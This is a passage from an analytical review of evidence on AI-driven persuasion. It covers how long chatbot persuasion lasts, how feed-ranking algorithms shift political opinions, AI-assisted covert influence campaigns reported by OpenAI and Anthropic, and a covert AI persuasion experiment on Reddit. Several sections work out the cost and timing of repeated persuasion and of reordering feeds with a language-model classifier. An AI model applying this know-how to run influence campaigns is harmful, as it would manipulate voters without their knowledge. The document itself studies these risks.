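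About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the participants another £1 and the same choice. Neither conversation still had a detectable effect, and Claude's lead over the canvassers had shrunk from 14.7 pence to 1.4 (interval −2.2 to 5.0). The charity keeps what people gave the first time, but a fundraiser would have to ask again to get more.

Signing a petition and giving away part of a £1 bonus require very little effort or money. Neither result shows that AI could get people to make a large donation, change their vote or take a personal risk.

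### Whether repeated contact adds up

If effects fade, a persuader can repeat the message. Each repetition might add to what remains of the earlier effect, restore the effect to its original size, or irritate people. Baum and colleagues tried to find out which happens with partisan news. Over three weekly surveys, they had Americans read a short article from Fox News against legalising marijuana, one from MSNBC in favour, or one about grocery shopping. Some people read a partisan article in both of the first two weeks and some in only one.

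The Fox article's effect was still present two weeks later, but the researchers couldn't tell whether two articles persuaded people more than one. No combination of articles had more than 148 readers, and the effect of two Fox articles could have been anywhere from −4.6 to 5.9 times the effect of one. They calculated that even a pared-down experiment would need about 11,000 people if two articles had twice the effect of one, and more if the second article had less effect than the first, which they think is more likely.

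Earlier experiments disagree about whether repeating a message moves opinions further. In one, a second dose of like-minded partisan news did so, but by less than the first. In another, repetition had no further effect. Opposing messages can also cancel the gains. A study of American voters who saw hundreds of adverts suggests that additional adverts have little further effect long before a campaign stops buying them.

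This tells us little about conversations, because an article repeats the same message, while a chatbot can continue from where it left off. Conversations should also be far easier to test. The number of participants an experiment needs falls with the square of the effect, and an AI conversation has an effect of about half a standard deviation (assuming a standard deviation of 25 points), compared with 0.14 for the Fox article. The experiment that would take 11,000 readers would therefore take about 850 people talking to an AI, or 3,400 if the second conversation added only half as much as the first. Hackenburg and colleagues call for research on whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

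Repetition may also provoke resistance. If chatbots make people avoid further contact, as the survey by Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggests, a campaign could lose its audience even if its arguments never backfired.

### How often a campaign would have to return

Suppose a conversation moves people by an average of 10 points, of which 4 remain after a month and 1.4 after ten months, roughly as in the political experiments. A campaign wants to keep the average at least 4 points above its starting level for a year. Assume that everyone keeps talking to it, that later conversations work as well as the first, and that no rival campaign responds.

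If each conversation only restores the original 10 points, the campaign has to talk to each person every month. At the $2.39 that Chen and colleagues paid per conversation with a survey participant, 12 conversations would cost about $29 per person a year, or $29 million for a million people. To hold a shift of only 1.4 points, the campaign would need to return once, after ten months.

If the lasting effects of separate conversations add up, three conversations close together would leave a shift of 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 points after ten months. The campaign could then need only three conversations for most of the year, at about $7 per person. The cost of maintaining a change in opinion therefore differs fourfold depending on whether the effects add up, which no experiment has established.

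The least realistic assumption is that everyone keeps talking to the campaign. If one person in ten dropped out before each new monthly conversation, only 31% would still be talking to it in the twelfth month (0.9¹¹ = 0.31). The owner of an assistant that people already consult wouldn't have this problem, and could repeat a message at almost no extra cost. The fact that a message's effect fades therefore protects people much less from such an owner than from a campaign.

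### When a short-lived effect is enough

An effect that fades within weeks can still decide an election. In the example above, a conversation held a month before polling day still has an effect of 4 points on the day, while one held the evening before has an effect of nearly 10, so a campaign that can afford one conversation per voter should hold it late. Human canvassers couldn't hold every conversation that late, because 100 of them would need about 29 eight-hour days to hold 100,000 conversations of 14 minutes each. An AI could hold them all in one evening if the voters replied. But rival campaigns could do the same, and some people would already have voted by post.

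Persuasion doesn't need to last if it leads to an act that people can't easily undo. A donation stays with the charity after the donor has lost interest, and a referendum result can bind a country for decades after voters have forgotten the arguments.

A government that wants loyalty, or a movement that needs its members to keep turning up, needs persuasion that lasts. An average shift of 1.9 points after several months is far smaller than adopting the "desired ideology" that Amodei fears AI could instil. Even the conspiracy dialogues, whose effects lasted, mostly changed one belief. Costello and colleagues found that belief in 15 widespread conspiracy theories fell by only about 3 points on average, and just over a quarter of the participants no longer leaned towards believing the theory they had discussed. Robbie Sutton, a psychologist who studies conspiracy theories, argued in Science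 News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories* that the psychological longings behind such beliefs remain after the belief weakens.

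## How social media feeds change opinion

Unlike a chatbot, which persuades people by arguing a case, a social media feed can change opinions by determining which arguments, jokes and insults from other people a user sees every day. Experiments on feeds seem to contradict one another. Researchers detected no change in political attitudes when they turned off the algorithm for Facebook and Instagram users, but when others turned on X's algorithm for its users, several opinions moved by about 5 percentage points in seven weeks.

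### How the software ranks posts

The simplest kind of feed is chronological, and shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. Most platforms now default to a feed algorithm, which chooses and orders posts separately for each user. X (2026) has published code for its algorithm and a description of how it works. When someone opens the app, the software gathers recent posts from the accounts they follow, and adds posts by strangers that resemble what they have responded to before. It drops duplicates, old posts and anything from blocked accounts. A version of the Grok model then predicts how likely this person is to take each of 15 actions on each post, such as liking it, replying, lingering over it or reporting it. The software combines the predictions into a score:

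**score = sum, over all actions, of (weight of the action × probability that the user takes it)**

Likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks and reports have negative ones. The software lowers the scores of posts by authors who would otherwise appear too often, then puts the highest-scoring posts first.

Suppose a ranking formula uses these invented weights: 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and −50 for a block. A post about a library reopening has a 5% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. A post insulting the opposing party has a 3% chance of a like, a 4% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a block, so it scores 0.03 + 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.38. The insult ranks well above the library post even though it is less likely to be liked. The formula counts furious replies the same as any others. The model also uses each response to predict what the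 user will do next, so someone who replies to one insult is likely to see more of them.

The formula can shift political opinions without referring to politics if the posts that get reactions lean one way or make the other side look bad. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the posts Twitter's algorithm selected with a chronological feed. The algorithm amplified emotional posts that were hostile to political opponents, and readers said these posts made them feel worse about those opponents. Readers also did not prefer the political posts it selected. Ranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced the hostility, but may have shown people more of what they already agreed with.

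Even a clear political tilt can arise this way. *Rabble-rousers in the new king's court* compared the two kinds of feed for 806 Twitter users in February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company. The algorithm gave right-leaning accounts more than their share of exposure, but most of the excess disappeared after accounting for agitating posts, Musk's own engagement with an account and its type of verification badge. Ranking by engagement would favour agitating posts whatever their politics. Musk was responsible for his own engagement and for the badges, but both could favour the right without an instruction to do so.

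### Turning the algorithm off

During the 2020 American election, Meta let academics experiment on Facebook and Instagram. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting users to a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Those on Facebook also saw less uncivil language. The researchers found no significant change in political knowledge, polarization on issues or affective polarization, which is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one.

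A second experiment tested the "echo chamber" idea that people become more extreme when they hear mostly from their own side. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, ranked posts from friends, pages and groups that shared a user's politics lower in that user's feed. These sources supplied 36% of what those users saw, compared with 54% in the control group. None of eight attitude measures changed detectably. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication.

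These studies could have missed small effects. Across their eight measures, Nyhan and colleagues could confidently rule out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. For affective polarization, Cunningham (2023) puts the margin of error in the Facebook experiments at about 0.03 standard deviations. The experiments may also understate the full effect of social media, because they changed one person's feed but not their friends' feeds, and surveyed people about six weeks in. Cunningham's rough guess is that the full effect could be 10 or 20 times what such an experiment measures. Twenty times 0.03 is 0.6 standard deviations, more than half of the 1.1 by which affective polarization grew in the United States over 40 years.

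The multiplier is a guess, and Cunningham has other reasons to doubt that social media is the main cause of American polarization. Polarization had been rising for 20 years before social media existed. Between 1996 and 2012 it rose most among the groups least likely to be online, and many other countries have had no similar rise.

Another weakness of the Facebook experiments is that the algorithmic feed contained unusually little untrustworthy content when it was compared with the chronological one. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to the feed around the 2020 election to limit false claims of voter fraud. In their data, untrustworthy news then fell by about 24% as a share of all news views. Guess and colleagues had reported 41% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic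 feed than in the chronological one, and a good part of that difference may come from the emergency changes. According to Courthouse News, the project's independent observer said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them widely. The criticism concerns what people saw rather than what they thought.

### Turning the algorithm on

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran an experiment without the platform's help. X lets users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, so the researchers paid people to use one or the other. They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 completed the seven-week experiment. Before it began, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers assigned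 each participant to one of the two at random, so some switched the algorithm on, some switched it off and the rest kept the feed they had.

| Outcome | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched algorithm on | Effect of switching on (points) | Effect of switching off (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Republican share of policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Call investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 | −1.0 |
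| Don't view Zelensky positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follow a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | +3.7 | +0.2 |

(The effects come from unrounded figures. "Republican" priorities are issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration, inflation and crime.)

Switching the algorithm on moved opinions to the right, but switching it off had no detectable effect. Party loyalty and affective polarization did not change in either case. The estimates for switching it on are rough because only about 1,200 people took part in that comparison. The interval runs from 0.8 to 10.2 points for the Trump question and from 1.8 to 13.0 for the Zelensky question. The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats largely unaffected, but the sample was too small to be sure.

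Gauthier and colleagues found an effect of 0.12 standard deviations when they combined all the questions on policy and current events. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects on Facebook only if they were at least that large. The two experiments changed different things and asked different questions, but their results are closer than "no effect" and "an effect" suggest.

The political balance of what people saw changed fairly little. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, and liberal posts were about twice as common as conservative ones in both. The sources of the posts changed more. Posts from news organisations fell from 26.7% of the feed to 11.3%, while posts from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. The average post in the algorithmic feed also had nearly five times as many likes. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study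 shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi interprets the opinion change as a by-product of competition for attention. In his view, the algorithm promotes whatever gets reactions, and on X in 2023 that happened to be more conservative content.

### Why switching it off changed nothing

A feed algorithm introduces people to accounts they would not otherwise have found, and they follow some of them. If they later go back to a chronological feed, they still see posts from those accounts. Gauthier and colleagues checked this by comparing the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on with those of people who had never switched. The share of posts by conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the first group. Among people who had used the algorithm before the experiment,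 switching it off had no significant effect on the politics of the accounts they followed.

In the Facebook and Instagram study, Guess and colleagues took the algorithm away from people who were already using it, and whose friends, pages and groups it may have helped to choose. Their result therefore shows that removing the algorithm for three months does little, but not that it did little when people first encountered it. The influence of followed accounts could also explain why leaving a platform seems to have more effect than changing the feed, since people who leave stop seeing those accounts too. In 2020, researchers paid people to deactivate Facebook before the election. Their estimate, which Munger quotes in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, was a fall of 0.026 units in support for Trump. It narrowly missed the threshold they had set in advance.

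The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Switching the algorithm on raised the share of people who followed any conservative account by only 3.7 percentage points, and most of the shifts in opinion were larger than that. Some participants may have added conservative accounts to those they already followed, but others must have been responding directly to what the algorithm showed them. No participant switched the algorithm on and then off again, so nobody has tested whether the new opinions last after it is removed. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also have differed from other users in ways that made them easier to influence. They were slightly older, more educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such differences did not change the result, but the researchers could not adjust for personality. No one has yet tested the effect of switching the algorithm on for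 Facebook or Instagram users.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

No one has shown that X's algorithm was designed to move its users to the right. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested, in a different experiment, what happens when someone deliberately reorders feeds to change how people feel. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans used X through a browser extension for ten days. After three days of normal use, the extension began to reorder some of their feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight traits, including contempt for the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship, and posts with at least four counted as hostile.

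One group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than its control group and, after a week, felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100 (interval 0.2 to 4.1). Another group saw 23% more hostile posts, all from its own side, and felt 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). Piccardi and colleagues compare these shifts to about three years of the national trend. People used X about as much as before, and 74% noticed no effect on their experience from the extension that reordered their feeds.

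Outsiders could do this with a browser extension, but whoever controls the ranking could do it to every user at once by adding a term to the score. The main expense would be running a language model to classify the posts. If a platform carries 100 million new posts a day and each takes 500 tokens to classify, most of them instructions, this would cost about $5,000 a day at the lowest prices of late 2026, 10 cents per million input tokens. The platform would have to classify each post only once, however many people saw it. X already has much of the infrastructure, because it runs classifiers on posts to catch spam and sort them into categories.

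A two-degree shift is small, however, and the researchers took their final measurement the day after the experiment ended, so their results don't show whether it lasted. The experiment also changed feelings about a party, which is different from moving people to a chosen position on an issue. The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues is better evidence that the choice of posts can change people's positions on issues, although nobody had chosen which positions they would move toward.

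A much longer test suggests that such effects don't simply build up with time. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used five algorithms meant to improve political discussion to reorder the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of 9,386 people for six months around the 2024 election. One algorithm promoted posts that showed compassion or careful reasoning and demoted insults, and another added stories from 95 credible news outlets. Together, the five narrowed the gap in feelings between the parties by 1.5 degrees, no more than Piccardi and colleagues achieved in a week. The comparison is loose, because the algorithms differed and the browser extension didn't work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling.

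The effect on the full index of affective polarization was 0.027 standard deviations. The Meta experiments, with a margin of error of about 0.03, could easily have missed an effect of this size. The changes reduced time on Facebook by only 22 seconds a day and increased time on X by 19 seconds, so a company could make them without losing much business.

### Facebook's own early experiments

Facebook tested its influence on voting during the 2010 congressional elections. On election day, it showed about 60 million American adults a reminder to vote, along with the faces of friends who had clicked an "I Voted" button. Smaller groups saw the reminder without faces, or nothing. Bond and colleagues matched users to public voting records and reported in *A 61-Million-Person Experiment in Social Influence and Political Mobilization* (2012) that people who saw the faces were about 0.4 percentage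 points more likely to vote than people who saw nothing. The plain reminder had no detectable effect. They estimated that the message produced 340,000 extra votes, most of them from friends of the people who saw it. A repeat of the experiment in 2012 also raised turnout.

The reminder was nonpartisan, but a platform could show it only to one side's supporters. In the invented election with a million voters, the leader was ahead by 8,000 votes. Reminding 500,000 of the rival's supporters to vote would bring out about 2,000 more of them and close a quarter of the gap, before counting any effect on their friends. Nobody would have to change their mind, and each user would see only a harmless encouragement to vote.

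The other early test concerned mood. *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion through Social Networks* (2014), by Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, reports an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users. For one week in January 2012, Facebook withheld some posts containing positive words from one group and some containing negative words from another. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote fewer positive words, but the difference was only about one word in a thousand. The study became notorious mainly because Facebook had not asked users for their consent, and the journal later published an expression of concern.

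Counting words is also a poor way to measure feelings, since people may copy their friends' tone without sharing their mood. Piccardi and colleagues instead asked people how they felt, using short questions inside the feed. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more rated it about 5 points higher. Neither difference was detectable in the survey after the experiment, so a feed's effect on mood appears to be short-lived.

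### Adverts matched to personality

Advertising gives outsiders a little of a platform's power to choose who sees what. In the best-known attempt to use this power, *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017), Matz, Kosinski and colleagues ran Facebook adverts that reached more than 3.5 million people. They used the pages people liked to estimate their personality. For a beauty retailer, for example, they wrote some adverts for extraverts and others for introverts. Adverts that matched the audience's personality got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than adverts that didn't.

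These are large increases in very small numbers. The beauty adverts reached about 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases, or about one for every 8,000 people. Eckles, Gordon and Johnson raised a more serious objection in a 2018 reply. Within the audience an advertiser picks, Facebook's software shows each advert to the people it predicts are most likely to respond, so the matched and mismatched adverts may have reached different kinds of people. Some of the gain could therefore come from who saw the adverts, not from how well the wording suited them. Buying cosmetics is also very different from changing one's political views.

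Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, made this kind of targeting famous. It obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users through a personality quiz. Only about 300,000 people had installed the quiz, but Facebook then allowed it to collect data about their friends too. The company worked for Ted Cruz's presidential campaign and then for Donald Trump's, and its executives boasted that they could target voters by personality. After newspapers exposed the data collection in 2018, many people concluded that the company had swung the 2016 election.

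Cambridge Analytica did misuse personal data, and American regulators fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 over its handling of users' privacy. But there is almost no evidence that the targeting worked. Nobody has published a randomised test of Cambridge Analytica's adverts, and Trump's campaign staff said they had relied on other data. Britain's Information Commissioner, whose investigators seized the company's servers, reported in 2020 that it had mostly used well-known techniques. Some of the company's staff had doubted its models and worried about its leaders' claims.

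Later experiments suggest that tailoring helps a little, and that simple tailoring provides most of the benefit. In *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), Tappin and colleagues tested adverts in advance to find out which worked best on whom. When all the adverts concerned the same issue, their targeting was on average at least 70% more persuasive than the alternatives. But the advantage appeared mainly on one of the two issues they tested, and targeting people by more than one trait added nothing. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found that political messages GPT-4 had tailored to individuals were no more persuasive than its untailored ones. Both results are consistent with the later chatbot conversations, in which personalisation added less than half a scale point.

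### Beyond American users of X

Gauthier and colleagues studied only active users of X in the United States, in the summer of 2023. Belén Laspra, a philosopher quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, cites a Pew estimate that 21% of American adults use X. If all of them had moved by 5.5 points on the Trump investigations, national opinion would have moved by about 1.2 points. That figure is probably too high, because it includes people who rarely open the app. But Laspra notes that journalists and politicians use X heavily and carry its arguments to people who don't.

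Studies of other platforms mostly measure what people see. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports 323 experiments with automated test accounts. TikTok recommended more Republican-leaning content in all three states studied, and most of the skew came from videos attacking the other party. Talal Rahwan, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that the videos' popularity could not explain the skew. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) reviews studies with conflicting results. Early work found that YouTube's recommendations led towards extreme videos, while more recent work found that they led towards mainstream ones. One study of YouTube's short videos, on Taiwan's election and the South China Sea, found that the recommendations quickly moved on to entertainment. Test accounts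 have no opinions, so none of these audits can show whether anybody was persuaded.

Even less is known about other countries. Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the causal impact of social media usage around the globe*, note that most research uses samples from the United States and Western Europe, although the effects probably differ elsewhere. They are planning a global experiment. An algorithm that promotes whatever gets reactions could push opinion to the left in a country where the left is more vocal.

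All of these experiments also share the limit that Cunningham identified on Facebook. Felton (2026) argues that an experiment usually changes social media for one person while everyone around them keeps using it as before, whereas the public debate is about what happened when whole populations adopted it. The difference could be large, because people who post also respond to the algorithm. Munger calls the effect on these producers the most important missing piece of the Meta experiments. If insults spread further than arguments, politicians and journalists have a reason to write more insults, and even someone with a chronological feed will see them. For much the same reason, Stray and colleagues expect their changes to have a greater effect if a platform applied them to everyone. Neither argument includes an estimate of the size of this effect, and a trial on randomly chosen individuals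 can't measure it.

### What outsiders can't see

X's published code shows how the score works but leaves out most of what determines the result. According to Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the January 2026 release did not appear to include the weights or the model's training data. The May release added a small trained model that anyone can run, but a different model ranks people's feeds. In the example of the library and the insult, cutting the weight of a reply from 10 to 1 would lower the insult's score from 0.38 to 0.02, below the library's, and users would not know why their feeds had changed.

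Reading the weights might not reveal a political bias either. Gregor Wiedemann of the Leibniz Institute argues that such a bias no longer has to appear in the code, because a model can learn from users' reactions that anger holds their attention. To find it, researchers would need to run the real model on real users' histories and compare which posts it ranked highly.

Platforms also change their software faster than researchers can study it. The Knight First Amendment Institute observed that platforms often adjust their weights, and that Twitter had already changed its published file once soon after releasing its code in 2023. Social Media Today reports that X then failed to keep that code up to date, and that Musk says the feed has been purely AI-driven since November 2025. So by the time Gauthier and colleagues' results appeared in *Nature*, X had replaced the algorithm they tested in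 2023. They also could not tell whether X altered it during their seven-week study. Similarly, most people working on the 2020 experiments seem not to have considered how Meta's emergency changes would affect their comparison. A platform that knew it was being studied could make its feed look better during the study. Browser extensions let researchers record and reorder feeds without the platform's permission, but so far only on desktop computers.

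## What AI-assisted influence campaigns have achieved, and what hinders them

Outside experiments, a campaign has to find its own audience, compete with everything else people see, and keep its accounts open long enough to have an effect. So far, AI has helped campaigns produce more material in more fluent language, but there is no good evidence that any of them has changed an election result. Such evidence would be hard to get, because votes have many causes and the most successful covert campaigns might go unnoticed.

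### Fake videos and fake neighbours

KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) describes how a Russian operation known as Storm-1516 attacked a Democratic Senate candidate two weeks before the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026. A new X account with few followers posted two videos containing a baseless accusation, and 15 apparently automated accounts shared the post at once. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos. One of the two videos had about 857,000 views within 24 hours, according to Alethea, a threat intelligence company. By late the next day, X had suspended the original account and one of the large ones, and the other two large accounts had taken down their posts.

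The operators probably used AI to make the videos, but they got their audience from the large accounts. View counts also don't measure changed votes. If one viewer in twenty could vote in that race, and the video persuaded one in 800 of those viewers, which is Kalla and Broockman's best guess for ordinary campaign contact, it would have changed about 54 votes. A shocking accusation may change more votes than a leaflet, but even at ten times that rate the total would be about 540.

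Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign propaganda at Clemson University, told KPBS that persuading anyone of anything is hard and that such operations can at best reinforce existing beliefs. Alethea's founder, Lisa Kaplan, thinks that posts so close to an election are meant to make people angry or afraid enough to affect turnout. If she is right, experiments that measure opinions would not detect this effect on turnout.

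Other fake accounts posed as ordinary local residents. UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections* (2026), which summarises a *New York Times* report, describes a study of posts about six races in five states by Cyabra, a social media monitoring company. Cyabra estimated that one in nine of the roughly 274,000 posts, taken from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X, was inauthentic. In Georgia's race for governor, bots wrote a quarter of the replies to the candidates' posts. This resembles the synthetic consensus that Schroeder and colleagues expect from AI swarms, although people ran some of the accounts by hand.

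Few people seem to have seen these posts. Real users accounted for 99.8% of views on X. If that means the fake accounts' posts drew the other 0.2%, as UA.News suggests, the average fake post had about a sixtieth of the views of a genuine one. (The comparison is loose, because the one-in-nine estimate covers all four platforms.)

Cyabra sells tools for detecting fake accounts, so it has a financial interest in finding many of them. Errors could also inflate its count. It classified about 19,300 of 168,000 accounts as fake or coordinated, but if its software wrongly flagged 5% of genuine accounts, about 8,000 of the 19,300 would belong to real people. The networks attacked candidates of both parties, and Cyabra did not establish who ran them or whether they changed any votes.

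Analyses published after the vote suggest that foreign campaigns achieved little. According to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*, the campaigns' activity did not surge around election day, and three China-linked groups of accounts on X got most of their attention from their own circles. The Democrats won by a wide margin, as many polls had predicted, so a large last-minute swing is unlikely. The result can't rule out an earlier swing, because the polls would already have reflected it.

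### Advertising made with AI

American campaigns used AI on a much larger scale in their own advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political adverts, estimates that advertisers spent at least $187 million on AI-made adverts in this election, compared with about $50,000 in 2024. That is about 1.6% of the $12.06 billion that political advertisers spent in the 2025–26 cycle, according to Digiday. The $187 million is probably an underestimate, because AI is difficult to detect and many of the adverts did not disclose it (The Standard, 2026). The money went on promoting the adverts, so the total doesn't show how much AI saved on making them.

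More than 90% of the spending on AI-generated political adverts supported Republicans, many of whom lost, according to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). Two Democratic candidates for the Senate, James Talarico in Texas and Abdul El-Sayed in Michigan, won despite being targeted. One AI-generated advert showed Talarico defacing a Bible with a crayon, and another showed El-Sayed laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11".

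These results don't show that the adverts failed. Voters were already discontented with the Republicans, who might have lost by more without the adverts. Campaigns that are behind may also be quicker to try outrageous attacks. Only a randomised experiment could measure the adverts' effect.

Strategists who spoke to KPBS blamed the adverts' absurdity. One voter remembered only thinking that they were clearly fake. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, expects AI adverts to be indistinguishable from others by 2028. Even then, they might do no better than conventional adverts, which already look real but persuade few people.

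Fakes can also do harm without persuading anyone. In a survey by a University of California San Diego research centre, 61% of Americans were concerned that deepfakes had affected the election. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, told CNA that fakes make it easier to dismiss real evidence as fake. He considers the gradual loss of trust in institutions a bigger threat than changed votes.

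Campaigns have also begun trying to influence what chatbots tell voters. The Standard describes CampSight, a tool from the left-wing group Run for Something that tracks what language models say about candidates and recommends ways to change it. But *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites Pew figures showing that only 8% of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. It also describes research by Jonathan Nagler of New York University, who found that people asked chatbots for political facts much more often than for judgements, such as whom to vote for. The midterms were therefore a weak test of the view that power lies with the owners of chatbots.

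### What the takedown reports show

AI companies can see the instructions behind some covert campaigns, because operators type them into the companies' own products. OpenAI rates the campaigns it shuts down on the six-step Breakout Scale, which measures how far material spreads beyond a campaign's own accounts. The table covers campaigns that OpenAI reported between June and October 2026.

| Campaign | Main uses of ChatGPT | Reported reach | Rating |
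| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two Chinese campaigns on data centres and tariffs | Comments, cartoons, work reports | Little or no engagement with most posts | 1 |
| Bogus Bylines (Iran), comments | Comments on the US-Iran war | Little engagement | 2 |
| International Burke Institute (Russia) | Posts promoting a fake think tank | Few views per post; Telegram channels with 10,000–20,000 followers | 3 (lower end) |
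| Bogus Bylines (Iran), articles | Editing articles and pitching them to editors | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | 4 |
| Dark Clark (Russia) | Translation, editing, internal reports | Public comments by politicians in several countries | 5 |

Short comments from fake accounts were the least effective. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes how Chinese operators posed as Americans and complained on X that data centres were raising electricity bills. The public was already concerned about this, but OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign spread beyond the operators' own activity.

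OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a think tank, the International Burke Institute, that claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts and published an index of countries' "sovereignty" that flattered Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere.

The campaigns in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* got further because they used real people and news outlets. Dark Clark ran a research centre in Latin America whose local employees apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. Its operators also faked recordings. In one, described in 24 Chasa's *OpenAI*, an employee of Bolivia's state water company appeared to say the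 government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz.

The Bolivian government publicly denied the story. This kind of response helps earn a campaign a high rating, but with it the government also tells the public that the story is false. The operators also had reason to exaggerate their success. They asked ChatGPT to find incidents in the target countries that they could take credit for, even if they had played no part in them.

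Anthropic's cases show how much labour AI can save. Mediafax's *Cum a ajuns sondajul despre Ceaușescu de la București la Sputnik* describes how a former chief editor of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used Claude to turn Romanian and Moldovan news into Russian articles. This let one employee produce as much as a team of editors. One post had about 2,090 views. Other outlets then published versions of the same story, so readers could mistake repetition for independent confirmation.

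Operators also used AI for office work. In the Central African Republic, a pro-Russian operator had Claude draft employment contracts requiring loyalty to the president and to Russia, and asked it which staff to fire, according to The Insider's *Claude использовали для выпуска материалов Russia Today, Sputnik и РИА «Новости»*. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) reports that Iranian state propagandists used Claude to plan the Supreme Leader's funeral.

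A 2025 case came closer to the forecasts of AI swarms. Candid.Technology describes a commercial operation with more than 100 personas, in which Claude decided when each should comment on, like or share other people's posts. Its clients' messages supported or undermined European, Iranian, Kenyan and Emirati interests.

Better production has not guaranteed an audience. OpenAI (2025) reports that the main X account of an operation called Stop News had 172 followers, and that none of its posts had more than four retweets. The operation's videos with an AI newsreader averaged about 5,100 views on YouTube, with no sign that anyone shared them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) concludes that engagement probably depended mainly on factors other than the use of AI, notably the popularity of the accounts that posted the material. This supports Tappin's argument that exposure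 varies more than persuasiveness.

### The campaigns nobody sees

Takedown reports cover only campaigns that somebody found, and clumsy campaigns are probably easier to find. Suppose there are 90 clumsy campaigns and 10 skillful ones, and investigators find 60 clumsy ones and one skillful one. Only one in 61 known campaigns would then be skillful, compared with one in ten of all campaigns.

AI companies also can't see operators who run open models on their own computers. OpenAI has reported that China's covert operations emphasise locally run Chinese models, so the Chinese accounts it bans may not be typical. Bans also cut campaigns short, which may partly explain their low engagement. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told CNA that governments may have stopped some attempts quietly and that targets have an incentive not to publicise them.

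Other biases make campaigns look more impressive than they are. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents its cases as the most notable and novel ones, not as typical misuse. Some failed campaigns also go unreported because nobody thought them worth describing.

A covert campaign also can't easily reach millions of people in public without somebody noticing. Researchers traced the Storm-1516 videos within days. Researchers are most likely to miss campaigns that work through private messages, campaigns aimed at a few important people, and campaigns that the owner of a feed or chatbot runs without fake accounts.

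### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

The University of Zurich ran a rare test of AI persuasion on people who didn't know they were taking part. It used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind. *Can AI Change Your View?*, the researchers' summary, reports that accounts using AI replied to 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025.

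Software randomly assigned each post to one of three methods. In the first, the models received only the post. In the second, they also received the author's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from the author's earlier posts. The third used a model the team had trained on comments that had earned deltas. In each case, AI wrote 16 candidate replies and another model chose the best. The researchers reviewed the comments for harmful content.

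| Who wrote the reply | Share that earned a delta |
| --- | --- |
| AI with the author's personal details | 18.0% |
| AI with the post only | 16.8% |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9.0% |
| Ordinary users | 2.7% |

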